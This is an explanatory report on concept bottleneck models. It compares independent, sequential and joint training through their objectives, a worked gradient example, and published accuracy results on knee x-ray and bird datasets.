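# Independent, sequential and joint training of concept bottleneck models

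## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is it judged on?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. It first estimates a set of properties that people have named in advance, called concepts, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. For example, a model that grades arthritis from a knee x-ray first estimates properties such as how large the bone spurs are and how far the joint space has narrowed, and then computes a grade from these estimates. Developers can train the two parts separately, one after the other, or together. This choice affects how accurate the model is and how its answer changes when a person corrects one of the estimates.

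### The two parts and their training data

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as ŷ = f(g(x)). The concept predictor g maps the input x to a list of k predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x), and the label head f maps that list to the predicted label ŷ. In their knee example, x is an x-ray and the label y is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of osteoarthritis. The concepts c are ten radiological findings, so k = 10. Four describe bone spurs and four describe sclerosis (hardening of the bone), with one of each for the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and the shin bone. The other two describe narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides.

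Nearly all of the network is in g. For the knees, g is a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, with an added layer that outputs ten numbers. The label head is a small three-layer network. To convert an existing network, Koh and colleagues resize one layer to k units and add a loss that trains each unit to match one concept.

That loss requires each training example to be a triple (x, c, y), so someone must have recorded the findings for every knee as well as its grade. At test time the model needs only the x-ray. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, regard the human work of annotating every concept as the main obstacle to using such models at scale. Koh and colleagues point out that the extra work may be smaller in medicine, because a doctor who has to look at the image anyway can record the findings at the same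 time.

### Why accept the constraint

The label head receives only ten numbers instead of the whole image, so it cannot recover any information they leave out. In return, a person can read the numbers and change them. Suppose that g predicts a large bone spur and f computes a grade of 2.4. A radiologist sees that the apparent spur is an image artefact and sets its value to zero. The label head then runs again on the corrected list and gives, say, 1.6. Replacing a predicted concept value with the correct one at test time is called an intervention. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) define this formally in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. If S is the set of concepts the person corrects, f receives a list c̃ with the true values for the concepts in S and the predicted values for all others, and the new prediction is f(c̃).

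Koh and colleagues explain why other designs that use the same annotations without the bottleneck don't allow a clean correction. A multi-task network predicts the concepts and the label side by side from shared features, so changing a predicted concept has no effect on the label. If the label head receives both the image and the concepts, a correction has some effect, but the label may still reflect the uncorrected finding through the direct path from the image. A third design trains a network on labels alone and then fits a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concepts from the network's internal activations. On the knee x-rays, the best such probe had an average error of 0.68 per concept, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, it would be unclear how to alter the activations to change only one finding.

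An intervention changes a concept value inside the model, not the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany severe arthritis without causing it. Replacing the predicted swelling with the observed swelling can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling only has to correlate with the grade for the label head to use it.

### Three criteria and a control

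Task accuracy is how well the whole model f(g(x)) predicts the label. For the knee grades, the usual measure is the root mean square error (RMSE), in units of the grade. For a classification task, it is the share of examples the model gets wrong.

Concept accuracy is how often, or how closely, g(x) matches the true concepts, averaged over all of them. This average can mislead when most concepts are absent from most examples, because a predictor that always predicts "absent" scores well. Low concept accuracy also suggests that interventions may not work as intended. If the unit labelled "bone spur" tracks something else, a radiologist who corrects it replaces the quantity f uses with a different one.

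The third criterion is the response to intervention, meaning how far the task error falls as a person corrects more concepts. Researchers usually simulate the person by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the recorded annotations, and they plot the task error against the number of concepts corrected. Models with similar task and concept accuracy can respond differently to intervention. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label head of their knee model with a single linear layer, both accuracies were similar before any correction, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

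The control is the standard model, a network of the same kind trained only on labels. It has the same narrow layer of k units, but they aren't trained to match the concepts. A version without the narrow layer had almost the same error. Its RMSE on the knees was 0.443, compared with 0.441 with the layer, and it misclassified 17.3% of photographs on a bird-identification task, compared with 17.5%. So if a concept bottleneck model does worse than the standard model on these two tasks, the requirement that its units match the concepts is a more likely cause than the narrowness of the layer.

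### Hard, soft and logit concepts

For a yes-or-no concept, g first computes an unbounded score, the logit ℓ. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) turns this score into a probability between 0 and 1, and a threshold at 0.5 turns the probability into 0 or 1. Developers can give the label head the logit, the probability or the thresholded value as input. For the concept "the wing is black", for example, a blurred photograph of a black-winged bird might have a logit of 0.4 and a sharp photograph of another a logit of 4.0.

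| Form of the concept | Blurred photograph | Sharp photograph | Value after a person confirms a black wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.4 | 4.0 | no natural value |
| Soft | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The label head receives the same value for both photographs when concepts are hard, but different values when they are soft. With logits, the second value is ten times the first. These finer values preserve the predictor's uncertainty, which can help the label head, but they also allow leakage, meaning they can carry information about the label that the true concept doesn't.

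How a person corrects a concept also depends on the form. They can set a hard or soft concept directly to 1, but no finite logit corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues connect f to the logits when they train it on predicted bird attributes, so they need a substitute value. They take the logits that g produced for that concept on the training data and insert the 95th percentile if the concept is present and the 5th if it is absent.

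Papers differ on what "soft" means. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses it for both logits and probabilities, while *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses it only for probabilities, which is the sense used here. Some hard models sample the 0 or 1 from the predicted probability instead of applying a threshold. These distinctions don't apply to the knee findings, which are grades that g predicts by regression, and a person can copy the true grade directly into the list.

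### The two datasets

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real-world datasets include concept labels. Most comparisons of training regimes use the two datasets that Koh and colleagues used.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study that followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. The data contain 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one of five visits over four years. No patient appears in both the training and the test set. Radiologists recorded 18 findings, and Koh and colleagues dropped the eight absent from at least 95% of the training data, leaving ten ordinal concepts. The annotations are specific to each image, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. Most of the findings have annotations from a single reader, but two readers assessed the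 grade and the joint space, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements.

Koh and colleagues merged grades 0 and 1 of the original 0-to-4 scale because the concepts cannot separate most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1. The study recorded most findings only for participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the dataset contains zeros for everyone else. The merged scale has four levels, from 0 to 3, and they predict it by regression. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so OAI is a favourable case for a model that has to predict the grade from them.

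Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of birds, and the task is to name the species out of 200. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a bird expert labelled 312 yes-or-no attributes describing properties such as wing colour and beak shape. These labels are noisy, since one worker may call a belly red where another calls it rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 binary concepts. Many of these concepts describe the same property, so Koh and colleagues correct them as a group when they simulate interventions. They assume that a person who looks at the wing will report its colour rather than answer a separate question about each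 possible colour.

With per-species concepts, a concept predictor that recognises the species can fill in all 112 values without detecting any of them in the image, and the true values identify the species with certainty. With per-image concepts, the label does not determine the findings, and even the true findings may not fully determine the label.

The majority vote changes many of the concept labels and makes the species much easier to predict from them. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the per-species values agree with the original annotations on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, or about 84% when only the annotations of which the workers were most certain are kept. They argue that a model that scores well above this level against the per-species values must be relying on cues to the species, because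 reporting only what each photograph shows would not produce such a score. They also trained classifiers to name the species from the original per-image annotations alone, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. A network could do better without the vote, because the annotations contain errors and it may see gradations that a 0 or 1 does not record. Still, Shin and colleagues reduced task error on CUB to 0% by correcting every concept to its per-species value, and the gap between the two results is a fair indication of how much the vote adds.

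The vote also changes what counts as a correct concept. Shin and colleagues give the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most of its CUB photographs and white underparts in a minority. After the vote, the "true" value is black even for a white-bellied tern, and a model that correctly predicts white from the photograph may get the species wrong as a result. High concept accuracy and concept corrections therefore mean something different on CUB than on OAI.

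### Where the idea comes from

Classifiers that identified objects by named attributes appeared in computer vision in 2009. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training images (*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, 2009). They assembled over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and described each kind by 85 attributes, taken from an existing table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. A system that had learned to recognise the attributes in pictures of some animals could then identify other animals from their descriptions.

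Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, worked on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 separate classifiers for traits such as age, hair colour and glasses, and gave only the resulting scores to a final classifier. This cut the error on a standard benchmark by about 24% relative to the best earlier method. Crowdworkers supplied more than 125,000 concept labels, each confirmed by three people, in a month and for under $5,000, though labels from radiologists would probably cost more.

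Neural networks that predicted labels directly from inputs soon became more accurate than these systems, and many researchers concluded that working through concepts necessarily reduced accuracy. Networks with a concept layer returned around 2018 for specific tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease. In 2020, Koh and colleagues named these networks concept bottleneck models and tested whether they were less accurate. They trained them on OAI and CUB independently, sequentially and jointly, and compared all three versions with the standard model.

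## How do the three training regimes work?

All three regimes use the same two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from the annotated ones, and the label loss L_Y measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. The regimes differ in the inputs used to train the label head f and in whether the label loss can change the concept predictor g.

### The three objectives

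Koh and colleagues write each regime as a minimisation over training examples i and concepts j. "Argmin" stands for the function that makes the sum smallest. Independent training solves two separate problems:

ĝ = argmin over g of Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f̂ = argmin over f of Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

On the knee x-rays, g learns to predict the radiologists' findings, and f separately learns to compute the grade from the recorded findings. At test time, f receives ĝ(x) in place of c, which gives it inputs that it was not trained on. Koh and colleagues truncated the annotated findings to whole numbers, so f trains on a few distinct values per finding, whereas g can predict any value in between.

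Sequential training keeps the first problem and changes the second:

f̂ = argmin over f of Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĝ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Developers train g as before, freeze its weights, and then fit f to its predictions. If g predicts one finding badly, f can learn to rely less on that finding. The concept predictor is the same as under independent training, as Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* For this reason, *SUB* (2025), a test of concept predictors on unfamiliar combinations of bird attributes, leaves out sequential models.

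Joint training solves a single problem for both parts:

f̂, ĝ = argmin over f and g of Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

In joint training, the label loss depends on g as well as f, so its gradient passes back through f into g. This gradient can move a predicted concept in whichever direction lowers the label loss, and λ sets how strongly the concept loss counteracts it. Because the concept loss is summed over all k concepts, the same λ gives it more total weight with 112 concepts than with ten.

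| Regime | Input to f in training | Input to f at test time | Losses that change g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | Predicted concepts | Concept loss |
| Sequential | Predictions of the frozen g | Predicted concepts | Concept loss |
| Joint | Predictions of g as it changes | Predicted concepts | Concept loss and label loss |

Some implementations fall between these regimes. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which trains agents to cook together in a simulated kitchen, implements the sequential regime with a stop-gradient. This operation passes g's predictions to f but blocks the label gradient from reaching g, so both parts can train at the same time without the label affecting g. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) puts a second weight, γ, on the label loss. Its hybrid procedure first trains g alone with γ = 0 and then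 trains both parts with γ = 1. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) also starts joint training from a concept predictor that has already learned the concepts. This report counts the last two methods as joint training because the label loss eventually reaches g.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) uses "independent" differently, to describe a label head trained on the original image features. That head receives neither true nor predicted concepts during training, so results for it don't apply to the independent regime of Koh and colleagues.

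### One gradient step

A training example shows how the label loss can work against the concept loss. Suppose a photograph shows a black-winged bird that isn't a crow, so the true value is 1 for the concept "black wing" and 0 for the label "crow". The concept predictor outputs a logit of 1, which corresponds to a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 for the black wing. The label head computes σ(2 × logit), so it gives a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 for a crow.

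Both losses in this example are binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. Its gradient with respect to the score inside the sigmoid is the predicted probability minus the true value. The concept loss therefore has a gradient of 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 on the concept logit, and the label loss has a gradient of 0.88 − 0 = 0.88 on the head's score. The head multiplies the concept logit by 2, so the label loss's gradient on that logit is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76.

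Training moves each quantity against its gradient. Under independent and sequential training, g receives only the −0.27 gradient, so the logit rises towards the correct answer. Under joint training, the total gradient is 1.76 − 0.27λ. With λ = 1, this is +1.49, and a step of size 0.1 lowers the logit from 1 to 0.85. The predicted probability of a black wing falls from 0.73 to 0.70 even though the wing is black. Joint training moves the logit towards the true concept only when λ is above about 6.5, where the total gradient becomes negative.

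If the steps continue with λ = 1 and the head stays fixed, the logit settles at about −0.42. The model then gives the black wing a probability of only 40%, so a threshold of 0.5 would mark it "absent". A real network would rarely move the logit this far on one example, because the weights of g also have to fit thousands of other photographs. Training also changes the label head. The gradient on its coefficient of 2 is +0.88 in all three regimes, because its input is 1 whether it receives the true concept or the logit. The coefficient therefore shrinks, and a black wing becomes weaker evidence of a crow.

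The two losses conflict when, under the current f, the true concept value supports the wrong label. If the bird had been a crow, the label gradient on the logit would have been 2 × (0.88 − 1) = −0.24, and both losses would have raised the logit.

The value of 6.5 applies only to a logit of 1. At a logit of 4, the concept gradient shrinks to −0.018 and the label gradient grows to about +2.0, so λ would have to exceed about 111. The concept loss therefore does little to stop the label loss from changing a concept value that is already confidently correct. If the logit fell from 4 to 3, the thresholded concept would still be 1, so the number of correct concepts would not change.

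In the bird photographs, only about one concept value in ten is "present" on average, so Koh and colleagues weight each concept's loss by this imbalance to keep g from mostly predicting "absent". The balance between the two gradients therefore differs for present and absent concepts.

### What happens at the extremes of λ

At λ = 0 the concept term disappears, and the joint objective becomes that of the standard model.

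Koh and colleagues describe sequential training as the limit of joint training as λ → ∞. Dividing the whole objective by λ shows why. This doesn't change where the minimum lies, but it gives the concept loss a weight of 1 and the label loss a weight of 1/λ. As λ grows, the label loss has less and less effect on g, while f still has to fit whatever g predicts. The match is exact only if a single g minimises the concept loss. If several do equally well, a very small label loss still favours the one whose predictions are most useful to f, whereas sequential training ignores the label when choosing g. Training with a very large but finite λ can also behave differently in practice, because the large weight scales up the gradients.

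No value of λ makes joint training equivalent to independent training, because joint training always trains the label head on predicted concepts, while independent training uses the true ones. The two could coincide only if g reproduced the true concepts exactly on the training data.

### What the label head receives in classification

On the knee x-rays (OAI), g predicts the findings by regression, so the label heads of all three regimes take numbers on the same scale. On the bird photographs (CUB), Koh and colleagues train the independent head on true concepts, which are 0 or 1, but feed logits to the sequential and joint heads. Independent and sequential training on CUB therefore differ both in whether f trains on true or predicted concepts and in the form those concepts take. On OAI they differ only in the first respect, so the results are easier to attribute to the training regime.

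Later work often passes probabilities to the head instead. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), the joint head receives probabilities during both training and testing, while the independent head trains on true concept values and receives probabilities only at test time. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also applies a sigmoid before the head in its joint models on CUB.

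The choice between logits and probabilities changes the gradient that reaches g. If the head in the example computes σ(2 × probability) instead of σ(2 × logit), the label gradient also has to pass through the sigmoid that produces the probability, whose slope at a logit of 1 is only 0.20. The gradient falls from +1.76 to +0.32, and λ has to exceed only about 1.2 for the logit to move towards the true concept. For this head the required λ stays below 1.76 at any logit, whereas with logits it grows without limit as the concept becomes more certain. A head with larger coefficients would raise these values, so they are not a general guide to setting λ. Koh and colleagues found that their joint model on CUB made more label errors when f received probabilities, and they suspected that the squashing by the sigmoid makes the model harder to optimise.

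The independent head f trains on hard concepts, which are zeros and ones, but g produces probabilities. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, run the head on possible combinations of concept values and average the results, weighted by how probable each combination is. For example, suppose f computes σ(2c) and g gives the black wing a probability of 0.73. The average is 0.73 × σ(2) + 0.27 × σ(0) = 0.78. The head would output 0.81 if it received the probability directly and 0.88 if it received the thresholded value, so the same trained model's output depends on how developers connect its parts at test time. With 112 binary concepts there are too many combinations to list, and Havasi and colleagues estimate such averages from random samples.

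Developers can also use hard concepts in the other two regimes, so the name of the regime alone does not determine what f receives. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding groups of examples on which a model fails, trains the label head on thresholded predictions for both sequential and joint models. In joint training, the label gradient can't pass through the threshold unless developers substitute an approximate gradient, because the threshold's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports "hard joint", "hard independent" and "soft independent" models as separate entries.

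### Training the head on images that g has already fitted

Sequential training only partly removes the mismatch between training and testing. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, write that there is no mismatch because f trains on predicted concepts. But those predictions are usually for the images g was trained on, and a network is usually more accurate on its training images than on new ones. As a result, f may learn to rely on the predicted concepts more than it should.

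The bird models of Koh and colleagues are especially likely to have this problem. They choose their settings on a validation set, then retrain on the training and validation images together until the model converges, so g has been fitted to every image outside the test set. If g's predictions on these images are almost all correct, f trains on inputs close to the true concepts, and sequential training loses much of its advantage over independent training. Joint training has the same weakness, since f also learns from g's predictions on the images used to train g.

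Researchers who combine the outputs of several models face a similar problem and have a standard remedy. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (2011) describes how to split the data into equal parts, train the first-stage models on all parts but one, and record their predictions on the part left out. After each part has been left out once, the second-stage model trains on the recorded predictions. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) calls it conventional wisdom that second-stage models should train on such held-out predictions to prevent overfitting.

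A concept bottleneck model could use the same procedure. With the data split into five parts, developers would train five copies of g, fit f to their held-out predictions, and train a final g on all the data. They would train g six times instead of once, and the copies might produce logits on slightly different scales. The expected benefit to sequential training is an inference from this older practice, not a measured result for concept bottleneck models. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* addresses part of the problem without retraining g, by calibrating the concept probabilities to reduce overconfidence.

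### Data and cost

Koh and colleagues train all their concept bottleneck models on triples (x, c, y), but two of the regimes don't need complete triples. Independent training needs pairs (x, c) for g and pairs (c, y) for f, and these can come from different sources. A hospital could train g on annotated x-rays and f on old written reports that list findings and grades, even if the images for those reports no longer exist. On CUB, all birds of a species have the same concepts after the majority vote, so independent training fits f to only 200 distinct pairs (c, y), which a field guide could in principle supply.

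Sequential training needs pairs (x, c) for g and pairs (x, y) for f. The head f takes only g's predictions as input, and *Selective Concept Models* (2023) relies on this property to train its later stages on the outputs of any available concept model. Developers can therefore fit f to images that have a label but no concept annotations. Because g has never trained on these images, its predictions for them are only as accurate as on new images from the same source, which also removes the problem of overly accurate predictions.

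In principle, joint training could use partly annotated data too, since an image without concept annotations can still contribute to the label loss. For that image, however, the label gradient would update g with no concept loss to counteract it.

Training g takes most of the computation. The label head is small (for the birds, a single linear layer), so training it separately adds little. Under independent training, the two parts can train at the same time. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* calls joint training more time-efficient because it trains everything in one run. This holds for a single run, but developers usually have to try several values of λ, and each one requires training the whole network again. The other two regimes have no λ, and developers can replace f without retraining g. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*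 does this, fitting several decision trees as label heads to one concept predictor's predictions.

The choice of settings also depends on the regime. On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues select learning rates and similar settings by task accuracy on the validation set. For a sequential model's concept predictor, g, they use concept accuracy because g does not predict the task label.

In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) classify more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models by training regime. About half use joint training, whereas *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* states that most papers report joint models with soft concepts. About half use sequential training and roughly one in six uses independent training, with some works using more than one regime. Many of the sequential works build on CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text.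 When such a model supplies the concept scores, little of g is left to train, and fitting a label head to those scores is the simplest option.

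## How accurate are labels and concepts under each regime?

Koh and colleagues measured the errors of all three versions on held-out knee x-rays (OAI) and bird photographs (CUB). The ± values below are two standard deviations across training runs with different random seeds. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Knee task error (RMSE) | Knee concept error (RMSE) | Bird task error | Bird concept error |
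|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.529 ± 0.004 | 24.0% ± 1.2 | 3.4% ± 0.2 |
| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.527 ± 0.004 | 24.3% ± 0.6 | 3.4% ± 0.2 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.543 ± 0.014 | 19.9% ± 0.6 | 3.1% ± 0.0 |
| Standard | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.680 ± 0.038 (probe) | 17.5% ± 0.8 | 9.3% ± 0.4 (probe) |
| Multi-task | 0.425 ± 0.010 | – | 16.2% ± 0.2 | – |

The merged knee grades run from 0 to 3, so a task error of 0.42 is a little under half a grade. The knee concept errors are in standard deviations, because Koh and colleagues rescaled each finding to a standard deviation of 1. A model that always predicted each finding's average would therefore have an error of about 1. The bottleneck models' error of about 0.53 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.84 between predicted and recorded findings. For the birds, a concept error of 3.4% means about four of the 112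 concept values are wrong in a typical photograph.

The ± values measure only the variation between random seeds. They don't include the uncertainty from testing on one particular set of patients or photographs, or any variation that would come from another team writing the code.

### Task accuracy

On the knee data, training the label head f on predicted instead of true findings lowers the average error from 0.435 to 0.418, but this difference is within the spread of the independent runs (roughly 0.41 to 0.46). The concept predictors g are equally consistent from run to run in both regimes, so the extra variation in the independent runs probably comes from the head. The independent head trains only on whole-number findings, and different runs may treat the values in between differently.

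On the knee task, joint and sequential training both give an error of 0.418 with the same spread, so joint training has no measurable benefit. Both errors are 0.023 of a grade, or about 5%, lower than the standard model's. The independent model's average error is also lower than the standard model's, but the difference is much smaller than the independent model's spread.

The results on the birds are almost the reverse. Training the head on predicted concepts rather than true ones makes no clear difference (24.3% error against 24.0%), perhaps because g has already fitted the photographs the head learns from. Joint training, which lets the label loss reach g, lowers the error by 4.4 percentage points, far more than the spread between seeds, and closes about two thirds of the gap between the sequential and standard models.

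Part of this gain depends on giving the head logits. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model on the bird data with the same λ but gave the head probabilities, and its task error was 22.4% instead of 19.9%. That is only 1.9 points better than the sequential model, whose head received logits. They did not report a sequential model with probabilities, which would be the proper comparison. The 4.4 points are therefore the gain from joint training when the head receives logits. When it receives probabilities, the gain could be larger or smaller than 1.9 points.

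### What concept supervision gives without a bottleneck

The standard model is trained without the concept annotations, so comparing it with a bottleneck model mixes two effects. The annotations may help the network learn useful features, while the bottleneck may prevent the label head from using some of them. Including a multi-task network in the comparison separates these effects, because it trains on the same annotations but has no bottleneck. Koh and colleagues tried several weights for the multi-task network's concept loss.

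Concept supervision lowered the task error from 0.441 to 0.425 on the knee dataset and from 17.5% to 16.2% on the bird dataset. The multi-task network was the most accurate model on the bird dataset. On the knee dataset, it was close to the sequential and joint models, and their spreads overlapped.

On the birds, the bottleneck appears to reduce accuracy more when the comparison is with a network trained on the same annotations without a bottleneck. The joint model is 3.7 points worse than that network and 2.4 points worse than the standard model. For the sequential model, the differences are 8.1 and 6.8 points. On the knees, concept supervision alone accounts for 0.016 of the 0.023 by which the sequential and joint models beat the standard model, so most of their advantage may come from the radiologists' annotations rather than the bottleneck. The remaining 0.007 is too small, given the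 spread, to show that the bottleneck improves the grades.

A developer who has concept annotations and doesn't need to correct concepts would therefore lose no task accuracy by choosing the multi-task network, and would gain several points on the bird dataset.

### Concept accuracy

Independent and sequential training use the same objective for g, so the small difference between their concept errors on the knee data (0.529 and 0.527) must be noise. The joint model's error is slightly higher, at 0.543, but its spread is wider and overlaps with the sequential model's, so this is weak evidence that joint training increases concept error. If the increase is real, it is about 3%.

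On the birds, joint training did not reduce average concept accuracy. The joint model's concept error was 3.1%, compared with 3.4% for the independent and sequential models, or about one fewer wrong value in every three photographs. This is plausibly because the majority vote gives all birds of a species the same concept values, so when the label loss trains g to recognise species, it also improves g's concept predictions. Learning the grade would help less on the knees, where findings are recorded per image.

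The way the joint models were selected limits what the concept results can show. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy among joint models that kept high concept accuracy on the validation set, which was λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds. The joint models in the table therefore have good concept accuracy partly because models without it were excluded. Koh and colleagues also plotted task error against concept error for many models and found little trade-off on the knees. On the birds, joint models with a sufficiently low λ had lower task error but somewhat higher concept error.

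Second, the concept error on the bird data does not change when a logit moves without crossing the threshold. Averaging over concepts can also hide a few that are predicted badly. To check for this, Koh and colleagues plotted the accuracy of each concept separately and found that the bottleneck models predicted the individual concepts well.

Models trained under all three regimes predict concepts far better than a linear probe fitted to the standard model. On the bird dataset, the probe had a concept error of 9.3% and an F1 score of 0.77, while the bottleneck models had an F1 score of 0.92. F1 gives no credit for correctly marking a concept as absent. The differences between regimes are small by comparison.

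### Smaller training sets and new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also trained the models on random subsets of the data. On the knee data, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data was roughly as accurate as the standard model trained on all of it. On the bird data, the joint and standard models were more accurate than the independent and sequential models at every subset size, and the joint model was slightly ahead of the standard model when data were scarce. To save computation, they kept the settings that had worked best on the full dataset, so tuning the settings for each subset might change these results.

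Another test used images of birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. During training, each species always appeared in its own kind of place, such as a forest path. These pairings changed at test time, so a model that had learned to recognise the place would name the wrong bird. Task error rose to 62.7% for the standard model, 48.2% for the joint and independent models, and 49.6% for the sequential model. Concept error roughly doubled, to 6.9% for joint training and 7.2% for independent and sequential training.

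The joint model's advantage over independent training disappeared in this test. Koh and colleagues attribute the bottleneck models' better results to the fact that many species share each concept, so g is trained on the concept against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The label loss, by contrast, encourages g to use the background, which may be why joint training lost its advantage, although the experiment did not test this. The backgrounds were also an extreme case, because each one identified the species perfectly during training.

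### Later replications

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* replicates the sequential and joint models on both datasets, using the same network designs as the 2020 comparison and averaging results over three seeds. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) report task accuracies on the bird dataset of 70.38% for independent models and 69.87% for sequential models, with no spread. The table below converts these accuracies into errors.

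| Measure | Regime | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird task error | Independent | 24.0% | – | 29.6% |
| Bird task error | Sequential | 24.3% | 24% | 30.1% |
| Bird task error | Joint | 19.9% | 19% | – |
| Bird concept error | Sequential | 3.4% | 7% | – |
| Bird concept error | Joint | 3.1% | 13% | – |
| Knee task error (RMSE) | Sequential | 0.418 | 0.41 | – |
| Knee task error (RMSE) | Joint | 0.418 | 0.38 | – |
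| Knee concept error (RMSE) | Sequential | 0.527 | 0.56 | – |
| Knee concept error (RMSE) | Joint | 0.543 | 0.58 | – |

The 2022 replication confirms that joint training improves task accuracy on the bird data, by about five points. It also shows a gain for joint training on the knee data, where the 2020 results were tied. It reports the standard deviation between seeds only as "under 3%", which could be relative to the error or in the units of the error itself. If it is in the units of the error, the difference between errors of 0.38 and 0.41 on the knee data could easily be noise. The joint model's 0.38 is also far below the 0.418 reported in 2020, where the spread was only 0.004, so two implementations of the same design can differ by much more than runs of either one with different seeds.

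The concept errors on the birds differ more between the original study and the 2022 replication. In the replication, the concept error is 13% with joint training and 7% with sequential training, or about 15 wrong concept values per photograph instead of eight. One likely cause is the concept-loss weight, which was 0.001 in the replication. The replication cites Koh and colleagues for this value, but they reported 0.01. A weight ten times smaller gives the label loss more influence on the concept predictions.

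Sequential training has no λ, yet its concept error was still twice as high as in 2020, so something besides the weight must have differed in the training or the measurement. The finding that joint training does not reduce concept accuracy on the birds therefore depends on the 2020 experiment and its larger weight. The smaller weight also seems to have done little for task accuracy, since the joint model's task error was only about one point lower than in 2020.

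Average concept error also predicts task error poorly among the sequential models. The 2022 model had twice the concept error of the 2020 model but almost the same task error. A head trained on predicted concepts can learn to compensate for consistent mistakes in them, and a logit on the wrong side of the threshold may still help to distinguish two species.

Zhang and colleagues write that joint training often gives the best classification accuracy and that independent training tends to do worse. The bird results support the first claim where a paper compares joint and sequential training directly. They do not show that independent training is worse than sequential training, which it beat by 0.3 points in 2020 and 0.5 points in 2026, though both differences are too small to matter. On the knee data, the average favours sequential training, but the spread is wide, as described above.

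### Why published bird results differ

The task error of Chen and colleagues' independent and sequential models is almost six percentage points higher than that of Koh and colleagues' 2020 models, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. Different image networks and different test splits are common causes of such gaps, but both seem unlikely here. Chen and colleagues' default image network is a pretrained Inception-v3, the same kind that Koh and colleagues used, and both groups test on the official CUB split.

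Errors rose by nearly the same amount under both regimes, 5.6 points for independent training and 5.8 for sequential. This suggests a shared cause, most likely in how g was trained. The form of the head's input is also an unconvincing explanation, because it could affect the sequential model but not the independent one, whose head trains on zeros and ones in any case.

One possible explanation is the use of the validation photographs. Koh and colleagues included these, 20% of the official training set, in their final training run. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they retrained their models this way. If they did not, their models learned from a fifth fewer photographs, which would lower accuracy under both regimes. Differences in learning rate, training length or the weighting of rare concepts could have a similar effect, so the cause remains uncertain.

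Their other results show how much such details can matter. Their own model ranks the concepts by how much they reveal about the species while overlapping little with one another, then trains several label heads, each on a different number of the top-ranked concepts. In a sequential version of this model, the head that receives all 112 concepts reached 73.75% accuracy, compared with 69.87% for their ordinary sequential model. The two models should be nearly equivalent, because once g is frozen, the heads for smaller sets of concepts cannot affect the head that receives all of them. The difference of almost four points must therefore come from settings they don't describe, or from chance.

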